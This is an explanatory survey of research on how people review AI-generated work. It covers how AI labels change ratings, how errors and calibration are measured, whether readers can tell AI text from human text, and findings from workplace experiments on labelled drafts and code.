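# Human review of AI-generated work: how knowing the producer changes judgement, checking, confidence and delegation

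## What a review of AI-made work involves and how it is measured

Human review of AI-generated work is a person's check of a draft made by an artificial intelligence (AI) system before the draft is used. Such review is becoming an ordinary part of office work. Wiles, Hsu and colleagues (2026) observe in *Putting AI on the Org Chart* that as AI systems produce more first drafts of text and code, people spend more time reviewing, correcting and approving them.

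A finance manager might receive a draft budget for one business unit, made up of a page of commentary and a spreadsheet. She knows from the covering email that the company's AI tool prepared it. She reads the draft, corrects a total that does not match its column and queries a travel figure. She then has to decide whether to sign the budget off or ask a colleague for a second look. If she signs it off with a mistake still in it, that mistake is an escaped error.

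### The steps of a review

Researchers can split what the manager does into six steps and measure each one.

1. Belief about the producer. The producer is whoever or whatever made the work: a person, an AI system, or a person using one. The manager takes her belief from the email, though she might also guess from the prose. Researchers usually just ask.
2. Rating. She forms an opinion of how good the draft is, which a study can record as a score or as a preference between two drafts.
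3. Checking. She looks for errors. Researchers count what she finds and what she misses.
4. Confidence. When she approves the budget she is more or less sure of it. This is her sign-off confidence, and Wiles and colleagues record it on a scale from 1 to 5.
5. Responsibility. If the budget turns out to be wrong, she will hold somebody accountable. The same researchers have reviewers divide 100 percentage points among themselves, their team, the organization's leadership and the AI system.
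6. The next delegation. She decides whether to hand the AI tool another budget, or even the authority to settle some budgets without her.

Researchers can measure delegation by asking people what they would recommend or by observing what they do. Wiles and colleagues ask people to recommend an arrangement, with options ranging from full autonomy for the assistant to no use at all. *Following Delegation Traces to Study Human Oversight in Interaction with Multimodal AI* (2026) proposes observing behaviour by recording how much control a person hands over, which checks the person makes afterwards, and whether the person takes control back. For the manager, the record might show that she gave the tool the whole of next quarter's budget, opened only the totals, and then rewrote the staffing section herself.

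Real reviews are less orderly than the list. A manager may settle on a rating halfway through checking a budget, and what she finds in it will shape her expectations of the next one. Measuring the steps separately is still worthwhile because one doesn't always predict another. For example, a manager can think poorly of a draft and still only skim it.

### The real, the stated and the believed producer

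The real producer is whoever or whatever made the draft. The stated producer is the one named to the reviewer, and the believed producer is the one the reviewer thinks made it after reading it. All three may differ. Suppose an analyst writes a budget with a chatbot and submits it under his own name. The real producer is a person using AI and the stated producer is the analyst, but a manager who thinks she recognizes a chatbot's phrasing may believe the chatbot produced nearly all of it. Her judgement about who made the budget is called source attribution, and she makes it whether or not anyone has told her who did.

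A stated producer can also be more specific than "human" or "AI". Some organizations present their software as an "AI employee", meaning an AI agent (a program that can take actions towards a goal as well as return text) with an ongoing role, often a name, and sometimes a place on the organization chart. One company could present a program to the manager as "the AI tool" while another presents the same program as a named colleague.

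Experimenters control which producer they name but not whether reviewers believe them, so Wiles and colleagues ask reviewers afterwards who they think drafted the documents. If a label changes the belief of only half the reviewers, and affects their behaviour only through that belief, the label's average effect will be half the effect of the belief. Dropping the unconvinced reviewers from the analysis could bias the comparison, because people who accept a label may differ in other ways from people who doubt it, and random assignment would no longer guard against those differences. Wiles and colleagues keep all the reviewers in the analysis and treat their answers as an outcome.

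### Why the work has to stay the same

Suppose a company wants to know whether the words "drafted by AI" change how its managers review budgets. Comparing how they treat AI-drafted and human-drafted budgets, each correctly labelled, would not answer the question, for the reason shown in the table.

| | Label says "human" | Label says "AI" |
|---|---|---|
| Really human work | A: true label | B: false label |
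| Really AI work | C: false label | D: true label |

The company compares cell A with cell D, which differ in both the work and the label. The label effect is the change in a reviewer's response caused by the stated producer when the work stays the same, so it can be measured only within a row, by comparing A with B or C with D. Comparing cells within a column, A with C or B with D, measures the effect of the work when the label stays the same.

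In an invented example, the four cells score A = 7, B = 6, C = 8 and D = 7 out of ten. The AI budgets rate one point higher than the human ones under either label, and the "AI" label lowers the rating by one point whoever produced the work. A and D are therefore equal, and a company that compared only those two cells would wrongly conclude that its managers treat both kinds of budget alike. The comparison combines two effects, D − A = (D − C) + (C − A), where D − C is the effect of the label on AI work (−1) and C − A is the difference in the work (+1).

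Comparing A with D can still be useful to a company choosing between an AI tool and another analyst, since it may want to know how each would perform in practice, labels included. But it needs to give both the same assignments. If it sends routine budgets to the AI tool and awkward ones to people, it will also be comparing the assignments.

Zhu, Weissburg and colleagues (2024), in *Human Bias in the Face of AI*, cover all four cells. Raters compare a text by a person with one by an AI system and choose the better one. Some raters see no labels, some see true labels (A beside D) and others see swapped labels (B beside C). The unlabelled pairs provide a baseline for how the texts compare on their merits. Because the two labels always appear together, the design cannot separate any gain from the "human" label from any loss from the "AI" label.

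An experiment can also keep the work the same and vary only how its producer is described. Under the plan that Bedard (2026) registered with her co-investigators in *AI Framing and Review Behavior*, managers checked the same drafts with the same errors, and only the description of the assistant varied. This design isolates the effect of the label, but it cannot show whether real AI drafts contain more errors than real human ones, because the experimenters chose the errors.

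### Counting what the reviewer finds

A planted error is a mistake that researchers deliberately put into a document so that they know the right answer before the review starts. State of Brand's *New Data Proves Your 'AI Employee' Is Destroying Trust* (2026), a marketing site's account of the managers' experiment, gives the example of a budget document with a claim that a contract would reduce costs and an attached spreadsheet in which expenses went up. A reviewer could find this error only by comparing the text with the spreadsheet.

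Each flag that the reviewer raises is either a true positive (TP), which marks a real error, or a false positive (FP), which marks something that was correct. A planted error without a flag is a false negative (FN). Three measures follow from these counts:

- Recall = TP / (TP + FN), the share of planted errors that the reviewer caught.
- Precision = TP / (TP + FP), the share of flags that mark real errors.
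- F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), the harmonic mean of the two.

Say the manager's budget contains 10 planted errors. She raises 6 flags, of which 4 are correct (true positives) and 2 are wrong (false positives), and she misses 6 errors (false negatives). Her recall is 4/10 = 0.40, her precision is 4/6 = 0.67, and her F1 is 0.50. *Extraction of Keyphrases from Text*, which evaluates four keyphrase extraction algorithms, gives an equivalent formula for F1 that is easier to do by hand: 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN), which here is 8/16. If she fixes the errors she found and signs the budget, 6 errors remain in it.

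F1 uses the harmonic mean of precision and recall so that a reviewer can't get a high score by doing well on only one of them. A reviewer who flags one obvious mistake out of ten and stops has a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.10. The ordinary average of the two is 0.55, but F1 is 0.18.

F1 has weaknesses, however. *Evaluation* (2020), a critique of these measures, objects that they ignore how well a person handles the correct items, depend on how common errors are, and make no allowance for chance. For example, a reviewer who flags every line without reading earns an F1 of 0.18 on a budget of 100 lines with 10 errors, but 0.67 on a budget of 20 lines with 10 errors, well above the careful manager's 0.50. F1 is therefore useful for comparing reviewers who had the same documents, but of little use for comparing scores from different studies. It also treats a missed error and a false alarm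 as equally bad, although few finance departments would.

Two conventions also affect the figures. When a reviewer handles several documents, Wiles and colleagues pool the counts before calculating, a method called micro-averaging. If a reviewer catches both errors in one document and 2 of 8 in another, pooled recall is 4/10 = 0.40, whereas averaging the two documents' recall would give 0.63. Wiles and colleagues also treat F1 as missing for anyone who raises no flags, because precision then requires dividing by zero. The rule is defensible, but it leaves out of the F1 average any reviewer who trusts a draft so completely that he flags nothing and misses every error.

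### Confidence and the second look

Calibration is the match between how confident reviewers are and how often they are right. For example, two reviewers might each approve the same ten budgets, six of which a later audit finds free of errors. If the first reviewer was 90 per cent confident in each budget, he was overconfident by 30 points. If the second was 60 per cent confident in each, she was perfectly calibrated. Both approved the same four faulty budgets, but anyone who knew her confidence would have known to check all ten again.

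This calculation requires confidence to be expressed as a probability. A rating of 4 on a scale from 1 to 5 doesn't correspond to a specific success rate, so such ratings can show whether confidence rises and falls with performance, but not whether it is too high or too low.

A reviewer who is unsure about the work can escalate it, which means asking for another person's review before it is final. In one version of the measure, researchers only ask whether she would like somebody else to look at the documents. Saying yes has no downside for her and looks conscientious, so it is weak evidence of how unsure she is.

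In the costly version, as Wiles and colleagues word it, a reviewer who escalates gains 3 tickets, the experiment's reward, if she caught fewer than half of the errors, and loses 3 if she caught more than half. If she doesn't escalate, her tickets stay the same. Let p be the probability she gives to having caught fewer than half. Escalating then gains her 3p − 3(1 − p) = 6p − 3 tickets on average, which is above zero only when p is greater than one half. A reviewer who wants as many tickets as possible should therefore escalate exactly when she thinks she probably missed most of the errors. The manager with a recall of 0.40 caught fewer than half, so she would gain 3 tickets by escalating.

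Wiles and colleagues use this choice to build a measure called escalation decision alignment. It equals 1 when a reviewer escalates after a poor review or doesn't escalate after a good one, and 0 otherwise. The measure is roughly similar to calibration but has a single threshold, so a reviewer who caught 45 per cent of the errors counts the same as one who caught 5 per cent. In an office, escalating has other drawbacks, such as taking up a colleague's afternoon or making a budget late.

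### Algorithm aversion and automation bias

Two ideas from psychology lead to opposite predictions about how reviewers go wrong with AI work. Algorithm aversion is a reluctance to rely on an algorithm even when it performs at least as well as a person. Zhu and colleagues cite a 2015 paper by Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey for the best-known form, in which people avoid an algorithm after seeing it make a mistake. Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated system's output without checking carefully enough for errors.

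An averse manager who sees the "AI" label can be expected to rate the budget lower than she would under a human name, query correct figures, escalate unnecessarily, and delegate less work to AI next time. Querying correct figures would lower her precision. A manager with automation bias can be expected to accept figures without enough checking and sign off with more confidence than her checking supports, so she would miss errors and her recall would fall. Aversion may help at the checking step, since a suspicious reader can catch more real errors while also querying more correct figures.

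One person can both over-rely and under-rely on AI. *Adaptive AI Delegation under Uncertainty* (2026) describes some decision makers who over-rely on algorithms and others who under-rely on them after observing errors. A manager might do both, trusting a tool until it makes an embarrassing mistake and distrusting it from then on. She might also give AI prose a low rating out of distaste but still assume that the arithmetic in it is correct.

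A missed error is weak evidence of automation bias on its own. Checking takes time, and *Delegation and Verification under AI* sets out a model in which workers with no psychological bias weigh the time it takes them and rationally check less than their institution would like. A label effect on identical documents is better evidence that belief about the producer plays a part, but it does not prove bias either, because a manager with good reason to expect fewer errors from one producer may sensibly read that producer's budgets faster. To call her biased, a researcher would have to know how many errors she should have expected.

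## Whether reviewers can tell who made the work

Many drafts arrive with no statement of whether a person or an AI made them. A finance manager who opens a budget forwarded by a colleague without comment might guess from the prose or from what she knows of the colleague's habits. Researchers test such guesses by giving people a mixture of human and AI texts and asking which is which.

Two rates describe how well a reader can tell AI texts from human ones. The detection rate is the share of AI texts that she calls AI, and the false alarm rate is the share of human texts that she calls AI. Random guessing makes the two rates roughly equal, so the detection rate minus the false alarm rate measures how well she can do this. If half the texts are AI, her accuracy is 50 per cent plus half of that difference.

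### Guesses by ordinary readers

In *Large Language Models as 'Hidden Persuaders'*, Meng, Harvey and colleagues (2025) took 25 real Amazon reviews of home and kitchen products and used a ChatGPT model, o1, to write 25 fake ones. Their prompt asked for casual language, varied lengths and a few spelling mistakes to match real reviews. Then 288 British adults judged the 50 reviews one at a time.

Participants labelled 35.8 per cent of the fake reviews as fake (the detection rate) and 34.2 per cent of the real reviews as fake (the false alarm rate), which gives an accuracy of 50.8 per cent. They recognized 65.8 per cent of the real reviews mostly because they tended to answer "real", which they also did for 64.2 per cent of the fakes.

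Participants' average confidence was 67. If they meant this as a percentage chance of being right, they were overconfident by about 16 points. Confidence did not correlate significantly with accuracy. Over the course of the task, accuracy rose slightly while confidence fell.

Results are similar for news articles. In *Can Humans Tell?* (2026), readers rated whether a person or a machine had written each article, and their ratings of human and AI texts differed by only 0.04 standard deviations. Small models that anyone can download did as well at passing for human as GPT-4o, a much larger commercial model.

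Ramos (2026), in *Is it Cake or is it AI?*, reviewed 30 studies of text, images and voices and concluded that people are generally unreliable at telling whether a human or an AI produced them. Of 24 results on text, only two were statistically above chance. That count is probably too low, because Ramos calculates each margin of error from the number of raters and ignores how many texts each rater judged. In one study, two raters of applicants' personal statements were right 97 and 99 per cent of the time. With only two raters, even a perfect score has a 95 per cent confidence interval that starts at about 34 per cent, so their result could not count as better than chance under this method. Most groups in the review score close to 50 per cent, but some individuals score far above their group's average.

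### Why a wrong guess can feel right

A cue is useful only to the extent that it is more common in AI writing than in human writing. Suppose that 95 per cent of AI-drafted budgets and, thanks to spellcheckers, 90 per cent of human ones contain no spelling mistakes. A manager who treats clean spelling as a sign of AI will find it in nearly every AI budget and feel that her method works, but she will also find it in nearly every human budget. She could discover the problem only by learning who made each one, which rarely happens at work.

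Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, recorded the cues readers used by asking them to explain their guesses. Each batch contained 60 short non-fiction articles. Half came from American newspapers and magazines, and a language model (the kind of program behind a chatbot) wrote the other half from the same titles and subtitles. Four of the readers either never used language models or didn't use them for writing. They correctly identified 56.7 per cent of the AI-generated articles but also mistook about 52 per cent of the human-written ones for AI-generated, and their average confidence was 4.03 out of 5.

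These four readers treated any fancy or uncommon word as a sign of AI. They expected people to write more grammatically than AI, but the human articles contained more errors. They were also suspicious of a neutral tone, which led to many false alarms. Tone would be an especially unreliable cue in a finance department, where nearly all budget commentary is neutral.

The shoppers in the product review experiment instead distrusted praise, and were more likely to call a review fake the higher its star rating. Meng and colleagues call this a scepticism bias. It helped the shoppers recognise positive reviews that were fake but also made them more likely to misjudge real ones, and they had no way of telling which of their answers were right.

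Jakesch and colleagues, as summarized by Meng and colleagues, found that people associate contractions, the first person and mentions of family with human writing. A language model can easily produce all three. *Intellectual Humility as a Cognitive Filter for AI-Generated Health Misinformation* (2026) cites the same research as finding that AI text can seem "more human than human" to readers.

### Readers who do much better

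Russell and colleagues also found people who were very good at the task. One of their first five readers, who edited AI text daily, was almost perfect. They recruited four more people with similar experience, and all four did well, so the first result was probably not luck. Individually, these five frequent users caught an average of 92.7 per cent of the AI texts in the first batch and wrongly flagged about 4 per cent of the human ones. Nobody had trained them or told them which answers were right.

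Over five batches, the five experts' majority vote was wrong about only 1 of 300 articles. The researchers tried to make the later batches harder. In one they paraphrased the AI articles, and in another they gave the model o1-pro a list of the cues the experts used and told it to avoid them.

The experts knew which words language models overuse, such as "testament" and "crucial", while the other readers suspected any elaborate vocabulary. The experts also noticed lists that always had three items and quotations in which every speaker sounded alike. One expert looked at names, which were a useful clue because 63 per cent of the GPT-4o articles and 70 per cent of those by Claude 3.5 Sonnet included someone named Emily or Sarah.

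Some individual experts made serious errors that do not show in the majority vote. One had caught at least 86.7 per cent of the AI articles in each of the first three batches, but took contractions and slang as signs of a human author. When o1-pro began to use them, that expert's detection rate fell to 16.7 per cent, and then to zero on the disguised articles. Another expert labelled 30 per cent of the human articles in one batch as AI-generated. An office document usually has one reviewer, so the individual rates are a better guide than the vote.

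Experts are also hard to identify by their confidence. On the first batch, the frequent users' confidence averaged 4.39 out of 5, only slightly above the 4.03 average for the readers whose accuracy was close to chance.

Meng and colleagues found no link between familiarity with language models and accuracy, which seems to contradict this result. But the two studies measured different things. Someone can use a chatbot every day to answer questions without ever editing its prose. How much AI writing a person has read closely matters, and so does the length of the text they are judging. The articles ran to as many as 1,000 words, while the real product reviews averaged 36, which leaves little room for a repeated phrase or a suspiciously uniform set of quotations.

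The experts may be less successful with a budget, which is mostly figures with a page of conventional prose. The experiment also used models from 2024, and cues such as names that a model often uses can disappear when its developer releases a new one.

### What the 251 judges compared

Office documents are often written partly by people and partly by AI. In *Can Humans Detect AI?*, Tabach (2026) studied this kind of mixed writing but, despite the title, did not ask people to tell human texts from AI ones.

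Tabach had 21 people write short opinion pieces on remote work. Most wrote one piece in favour and one against, which produced 41 usable documents. All the writers had the same chatbot to help. Twelve saw a notice that an AI detection tool would analyse their submission, and the other nine did not. Tabach then showed 251 judges pairs of documents that argued the same side, one by a warned writer and one by an unwarned writer, and asked which one a human had written. He didn't tell the judges that both writers had the chatbot.

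Tabach scored each document from 0 to 1 for how closely it matched a single chatbot reply, with 1 meaning a straight copy. The median was 0.978 for unwarned writers and 0.953 for warned ones. Most people in both groups had therefore pasted in a reply with few changes, so most pairs had no right answer.

Judges chose the warned writer's document in 54.13 per cent of 1,999 judgements. If the judgements were independent, a difference this large would arise by chance about once in 4,000 experiments (p = 0.000243). But they weren't independent, because each judge made about eight of them and the same 41 documents appeared repeatedly. Tabach acknowledges that this may make his p-value too small.

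A second problem is that one of the warned writers wrote both pieces without sending the chatbot a message. Judges picked those two documents in 133 of 178 pairs, or 75 per cent. Tabach notes that the overall effect weakens without this writer but maintains that no single document drives it. That is less certain than he suggests. In the remaining 1,821 pairs, judges chose the warned document 949 times, or 52.1 per cent, and the same test gives a p-value of about 0.07, which is above the usual threshold of 0.05 even before any correction for repeated judges and documents.

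The judges may have been fairly good at recognizing a piece that a person really had written, at least when it was paired with one that came largely from a chatbot, and close to guessing the rest of the time. The evidence for this is weak because it comes from a single writer. Judges who rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 chose the warned document slightly more often, in 57 to 58 per cent of pairs, but some of that may also come from the same two pieces.

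### Academic reviewers and false accusations

Peer reviewers' knowledge of their subject does not seem to help them much in telling who wrote a text. In studies that Ramos lists, 20 experienced surgeons correctly identified the source of 54 per cent of full-length manuscripts in their own field, and 17 medical school admissions readers did so for 56 per cent of personal statements. In a German study, 63 university lecturers recognized 57 per cent of AI texts and 64 per cent of human ones, attributing the other 36 per cent of human texts to AI.

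For *The great AI witch hunt*, Hadan, Wang and colleagues surveyed 17 reviewers for leading human-computer interaction conferences in April and May 2024. Each read two research abstracts in three versions: the original, a paraphrase by Google's Gemini, and one that Gemini generated using the paper as a reference. The reviewers rated AI involvement from 0 (completely human) to 10 (completely AI).

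Every original dated from before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, so the correct score for the originals was zero, but the reviewers gave them an average of 4.44. The generated versions averaged 5.12, a difference too small to be statistically significant in a group of this size. The paraphrased versions scored lowest, at 2.74, so the reviewers saw less AI in abstracts reworded by Gemini than in those written without AI. Their comments also contradicted one another about what AI writing looks like. These reviewers may be more suspicious than most, because the survey was open only to people who had already encountered or suspected undisclosed AI use in a submission.

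The harm from false alarms depends on how common AI-generated work is. The table shows the chance that a text judged to be AI-generated really is, assuming that one text in ten is AI-generated.

| Readers | Detection rate | False alarm rate | Chance that an accused text is AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adults judging product reviews (Meng and colleagues) | 35.8% | 34.2% | 10% |
| Readers who don't write with AI (Russell and colleagues) | 56.7% | 51.7% | 11% |
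| German lecturers (Ramos) | 57% | 36% | 15% |
| Frequent users, individually (Russell and colleagues) | 92.7% | 4.0% | 72% |

The last figure comes from a hypothetical set of 100 texts, 10 written by AI and 90 by humans. A frequent user would flag about 9.3 of the AI texts and 3.6 of the human ones, so 9.3 out of 12.9 accusations would be correct. More than a quarter of the accusations made by even these experts would be wrong. For the first group, an accusation is no more informative than picking a text at random.

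Detection software helps only in some cases. On articles that were wholly human or wholly AI, Russell and colleagues found that one commercial detector, Pangram, matched the experts' majority vote. Mixed work is harder to classify. In *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable*, Saha, Juneja and colleagues (2026) tested five detectors on peer reviews with different amounts of AI help. All five classified some reviews as AI-generated when a person had written them and used AI only to polish the language. Several conferences and journals allow such polishing, so a detector could lead them to accuse reviewers who had followed the rules. Asking a chatbot is no better, at least for short texts. The seven chatbots that Meng and colleagues tested correctly classified between 36 and 50 per cent of the product reviews.

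### Suspicion where nobody has asked

All these experiments prompt people to think about AI. Dibia (2026), in *Is This Book AI-Generated?*, looked for suspicion that readers express unprompted. He collected 863 critical reviews (one to three stars) of 78 Amazon bestsellers in eight categories. A language model flagged 38 of the reviews, or 4.4 per cent, as alleging that AI had written the book. On closer reading, two of the 38 made no such claim.

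Two of the accusations concerned books published in 2018 and 2019, before chatbots like ChatGPT existed, so the reviewers were using "AI" to describe writing they found generic. Dibia calls this ambient suspicion. He contrasts it with corroborated suspicion, in which several reviewers of one book independently point to something concrete, such as an author who doesn't seem to exist or a picture in a colouring book with leaves growing out of a character's head. Reviewers don't need an ear for prose to notice such evidence, and it is probably more reliable than a judgement of style.

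Most accusations had weaker support. Of the 36 that Dibia could classify, eight rested mainly on prose style and seven on shallow content, and another seven gave no evidence. Four cited poor writing, including bad grammar and editing, but the experts in the detection experiment had treated flawless grammar as a sign of AI, so a reader who accepted both cues could accuse almost any text.

Reviewers who complained strongly of shallow content were also more likely to allege AI authorship when the book was about AI. Of these reviews, 13.0 per cent did so for books about AI, compared with 7.0 per cent for other technical books and 4.4 per cent for non-technical ones. The subject may prompt disappointed readers to suspect AI, but books about AI may also contain more AI text. Dibia can't separate these explanations without knowing who wrote the books.

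Guides to computer security exams also attracted suspicion. They are formulaic because they follow a published list of exam topics. Budgets that follow a company template might look suspicious for the same reason.

Dibia argues that readers penalise work they suspect is AI-generated, much as they penalise work openly labelled as AI. Reviews alleging AI were harsher, with 68 per cent giving one star compared with 50 per cent of the other critical reviews. Suspecting AI may have lowered the ratings, or readers may have suspected AI because they disliked the book. The analysis covered only critical reviews, so it cannot show how often readers suspect AI and still give five stars.

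### Unlabelled documents at work

A manager who reviews an unlabelled budget still has some belief about its producer, even if she only assumes that a colleague wrote it in the usual way. That belief may change as she reads. If she finds a clumsy paragraph and two wrong totals on the first page, she may decide that a chatbot drafted the budget and check the rest differently. Her belief is then partly a result of the errors, so it is hard to tell afterwards whether suspicion led her to find them.

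This also affects how to interpret experiments, because reviewers who see no label still have beliefs about who produced the work. If most of them assume a person did it, adding a "human" label will change little, while an "AI" label may change a lot. If they already suspect AI, the reverse could happen.

Warning staff that any document could contain AI work may not help them identify it. *Intellectual Humility as a Cognitive Filter for AI-Generated Health Misinformation* describes an experiment by Köbis and Mossink (2021) in which such a warning lowered trust in the texts without significantly improving detection. In a small study of 21 people in Ramos's review, however, those who knew that their conversation partner might be a chatbot were right 85 per cent of the time, compared with 52 per cent for those who didn't. But people in a conversation can ask questions to test their partner,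 which reviewers can't do with a finished budget.

A manager may also grow more suspicious as she works through a pile of documents. *Can Humans Tell?* found that readers' accuracy improved over the first 15 to 20 news items but declined after about 30, when they increasingly answered "fake". The shoppers and Tabach's judges showed no such decline, so the effect may depend on the task. Where it does occur, a manager could decide at the end of the day that an unlabelled budget was machine-made when she would have thought it human-made that morning.

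## What an AI label does to the rating of the work

Readers who cannot tell AI writing from human writing may still rate it differently once they are told who or what produced it. Most experiments that vary the label on the same work find that an AI label lowers the rating, usually by a modest amount. The exceptions come from workplaces. Managers at a consulting firm rated drafts higher when they knew whether analysts had used ChatGPT, and Microsoft engineers rated code with no detectable difference when it was labelled as AI-generated.

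### The same texts with the labels swapped

Zhu and colleagues had versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Llama reword Wikipedia introductions to make them more readable, summarize news articles and write persuasive paragraphs on controversial topics. Each AI text had a human-written counterpart, and workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid jobs, chose between the two. Three workers judged each pair under each labelling condition, which gave 16,200 judgements.

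The table shows how often they chose the text that a person had really written.

| Task | No labels | True labels | Swapped labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewording | 48.8% | 64.8% | 31.6% |
| Summaries | 45.0% | 60.8% | 23.5% |
| Persuasion | 48.9% | 63.7% | 31.6% |

Without labels, the workers slightly preferred the AI texts in all three tasks. With true labels, more than 60 per cent chose the human text. When the labels were swapped, so that the human text was labelled "AI Generated", fewer than a third chose it.

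These figures also allow a rough comparison of the effects of the label and the writing. If w is the human text's advantage as writing and l is the advantage of the "human" label, both in percentage points, then the human text's share is 50 + w + l with true labels and 50 + w − l with swapped labels. For the summaries, the two shares are 60.8 and 23.5, so l is about 19 and w is about −8. The workers found the AI summaries somewhat better, but the label influenced their choice more than twice as much as the writing did. In the other two tasks, l is about 16 and w is about −2. The calculation assumes that the "human" label helps human and AI texts equally.

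Zhu and colleagues report the changes as relative percentages, which can make them look larger. The 32.9 per cent increase they report for rewording is a rise of 16 percentage points, from 48.8 to 64.8 per cent.

Even the changes in points may exaggerate how much opinions changed. A worker who thinks two summaries are almost equally good still has to pick one, and the label may decide which. Many workers can therefore change their choice without thinking much less of the text they reject. A finance manager usually reviews one draft of a budget at a time, so experiments in which people score a single piece of work are closer to her situation.

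### Stories, poems and AI as a person's tool

The largest set of such experiments concerns creative writing. *The Artificial Intelligence Disclosure Penalty* (2026), by Raj, Berg and Seamans, covers 16 preregistered experiments run between March 2023 and June 2024 with 27,491 participants. It reports that people rated writing lower when they believed an AI model had written it or helped to write it. The average drop was 6.2 per cent, according to Michigan Ross' *Readers Less Favorable Toward AI-Generated Creative Writing, Berg Research Finds*. A drop of that size would lower a story's score from 5 out of 7 to about 4.7.

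The researchers then tried to make the penalty disappear. Dolan (2026), in *People consistently devalue creative writing generated by artificial intelligence*, describes the attempts:

- They changed the writing itself, using poems and prose, first-person and third-person narrators, different emotional tones, and characters who were humans, aliens, animals or robots.
- They asked some of 3,590 participants to judge the text as art and others to judge qualities such as coherence and logic.
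- They had participants read articles about the impressive abilities of machines before the story, and in some versions gave the software a name and a gender.
- They described the writing as a collaboration between a person and a machine.

None of these reliably reduced the penalty. The test that used a name and a gender is relevant to companies that present a program as a colleague, although fiction readers may want different things from an author than managers want from an assistant.

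Three of the experiments tested collaboration, using both ChatGPT's stories and award-winning stories by people. Participants who were told that a person had used AI as a tool judged the story as harshly as if AI had written it alone. If the same were true of budgets, an analyst who carefully reworked a chatbot's draft would get no credit for that work in the rating once he disclosed the chatbot.

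Raj and colleagues found that perceived authenticity best explained the lower ratings. However, the same participants judged authenticity and rated the stories, so some may have called a story inauthentic because they already disliked it. Authenticity probably also matters less in a budget than in a poem.

In a 2023 draft, *Art-ificial Intelligence*, the same team reported that disclosure had no meaningful effect on ratings of short stories but lowered ratings of emotionally evocative poems. Raj and colleagues withdrew that draft in June 2024. The two papers may differ because an average drop of about 6 per cent is easy to miss without many participants.

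### Which raters mark AI help down most

Li, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *How Does the Disclosure of AI Assistance Affect the Perceptions of Writing?*, distinguished between two kinds of AI help. They collected 407 short essays and stories. Some writers worked alone, some used ChatGPT only to polish their own draft, and others started from a draft by ChatGPT and directed the revisions. A separate group of 786 people then rated the pieces from 1 to 5 stars. About half of the raters learned how the writer had used ChatGPT, and the rest did not.

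Telling raters that ChatGPT had produced the first draft lowered their ratings of both essays and stories. Telling them that it had only polished the text lowered the ratings of stories but had no significant effect on essays. Telling them that the writer had worked alone made no significant difference. The amount of AI help therefore seems to matter, at least for essays. In the creative-writing experiments, by contrast, a person's involvement did not raise the ratings.

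The penalty also depended on how well the rater knew ChatGPT. Among people who knew little about it, disclosing an AI draft lowered ratings by 0.39 stars for essays and 0.28 for stories. Raters who knew ChatGPT well contributed little to this drop, but the penalty for stories polished with AI came mainly from them, at 0.26 stars.

Li and colleagues also conclude, on weaker evidence, that people who are confident in their own writing penalize AI help more. For essays with an AI draft, confident writers took off 0.32 stars and less confident ones 0.23, but the margins of error overlap heavily (0.16 to 0.48 and 0.02 to 0.44). For stories, only the confident writers lowered their ratings significantly. Attitudes toward AI may also matter. *LLM or Human?* (2026), a study of how people judge research summaries, cites research in which people with positive views of AI lost less trust after disclosure,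 while demographic characteristics made little difference.

Because raters react differently to disclosure, it made their scores for the same piece more varied. This was clearest for essays that ChatGPT had drafted and stories that it had polished. An analyst who discloses AI help therefore faces a lower and less predictable score on average, because the score depends more on which manager reviews the budget.

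In Li and colleagues' experiment, pieces drafted by ChatGPT received higher ratings than pieces people wrote alone, and could still receive higher ratings despite the penalty for disclosure. The writers had chosen how to work, so the comparison cannot show that ChatGPT caused the higher ratings. Disclosure reduced the number of AI-drafted essays in the top 10 and 20 per cent, but hardly changed the ranking of stories.

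### The consultants who rated disclosed work higher

Of these experiments, the one in *GPT in the Loop*, by Yang, Allen and colleagues, has the setting most like a manager reviewing an analyst's draft. Two master's students with consulting experience acted as junior analysts. They prepared four slide decks requested by fictitious clients, without AI, and then used ChatGPT to improve each one. In June 2023, mid-level managers from a major consulting firm evaluated both versions of two of the decks during a training session on generative AI. The researchers randomly assigned the managers to two classrooms and told only one which version involved ChatGPT.

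The informed managers were willing to put about 13 percentage points more of a deck's content into a client pitch, a large difference given that the average across all ratings was 56 per cent. They also tended to find the decks more engaging and to think a partner at the firm would be more likely to accept them, but these differences were not significant at the 5 per cent level.

This result deserves weight because the raters were professionals judging the kind of work they commission, and because the question about the client pitch is closer to a real decision than a star rating is. Knowing that ChatGPT had helped with some decks made the raters think the analysts had spent about a quarter less time on them than on the decks made without it, but they did not rate those decks significantly lower.

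But disclosure raised the ratings of both versions by nearly the same amount, 13.4 points for the decks made without ChatGPT and 12.6 for those made with it, and a preference for AI work cannot explain an increase in both. The managers' beliefs support the same conclusion. In the uninformed classroom, managers thought ChatGPT had contributed to each version 77 per cent of the time. In the informed classroom, they thought so 76 per cent of the time for the ChatGPT version and 41 per cent for the other. Disclosure therefore hardly changed what managers believed about the ChatGPT decks, but their ratings of those decks still rose.

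One possible reason is that the managers appreciated openness. A manager who suspects that an analyst has quietly used a chatbot may be relieved by a clear statement either way. However, only 27 of the 45 managers who signed up completed both parts, 16 in the informed classroom and 11 in the other. Any other difference between the rooms, such as the mood of the discussion, would look like an effect of disclosure. Yang and colleagues call their results preliminary. The study provides some evidence that managers welcome disclosure, but very little evidence that the words "made with AI" make a draft look better to them.

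### Code with a labelled author

Software engineers routinely review one another's code before it goes into a product, so code review is a good place to test labels at work. In *Where AI Use Is Normalized*, Butler, Murphy-Hill and colleagues (2026) asked 447 engineers at Microsoft to review the same four pieces of code in October and November 2025. A line in the accompanying message labelled each piece as either AI-assisted or written without AI. The researchers also varied the author's job title between junior (Level 1) and senior (Principal).

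The AI line had no detectable effect on ratings of the code or its author. However, labelling identical code as a Principal engineer's work raised its rating by 0.15 standard deviations, and engineers judged it to be of better quality, more readable and more secure. Information about the author therefore did influence them, which makes the lack of an AI effect more informative.

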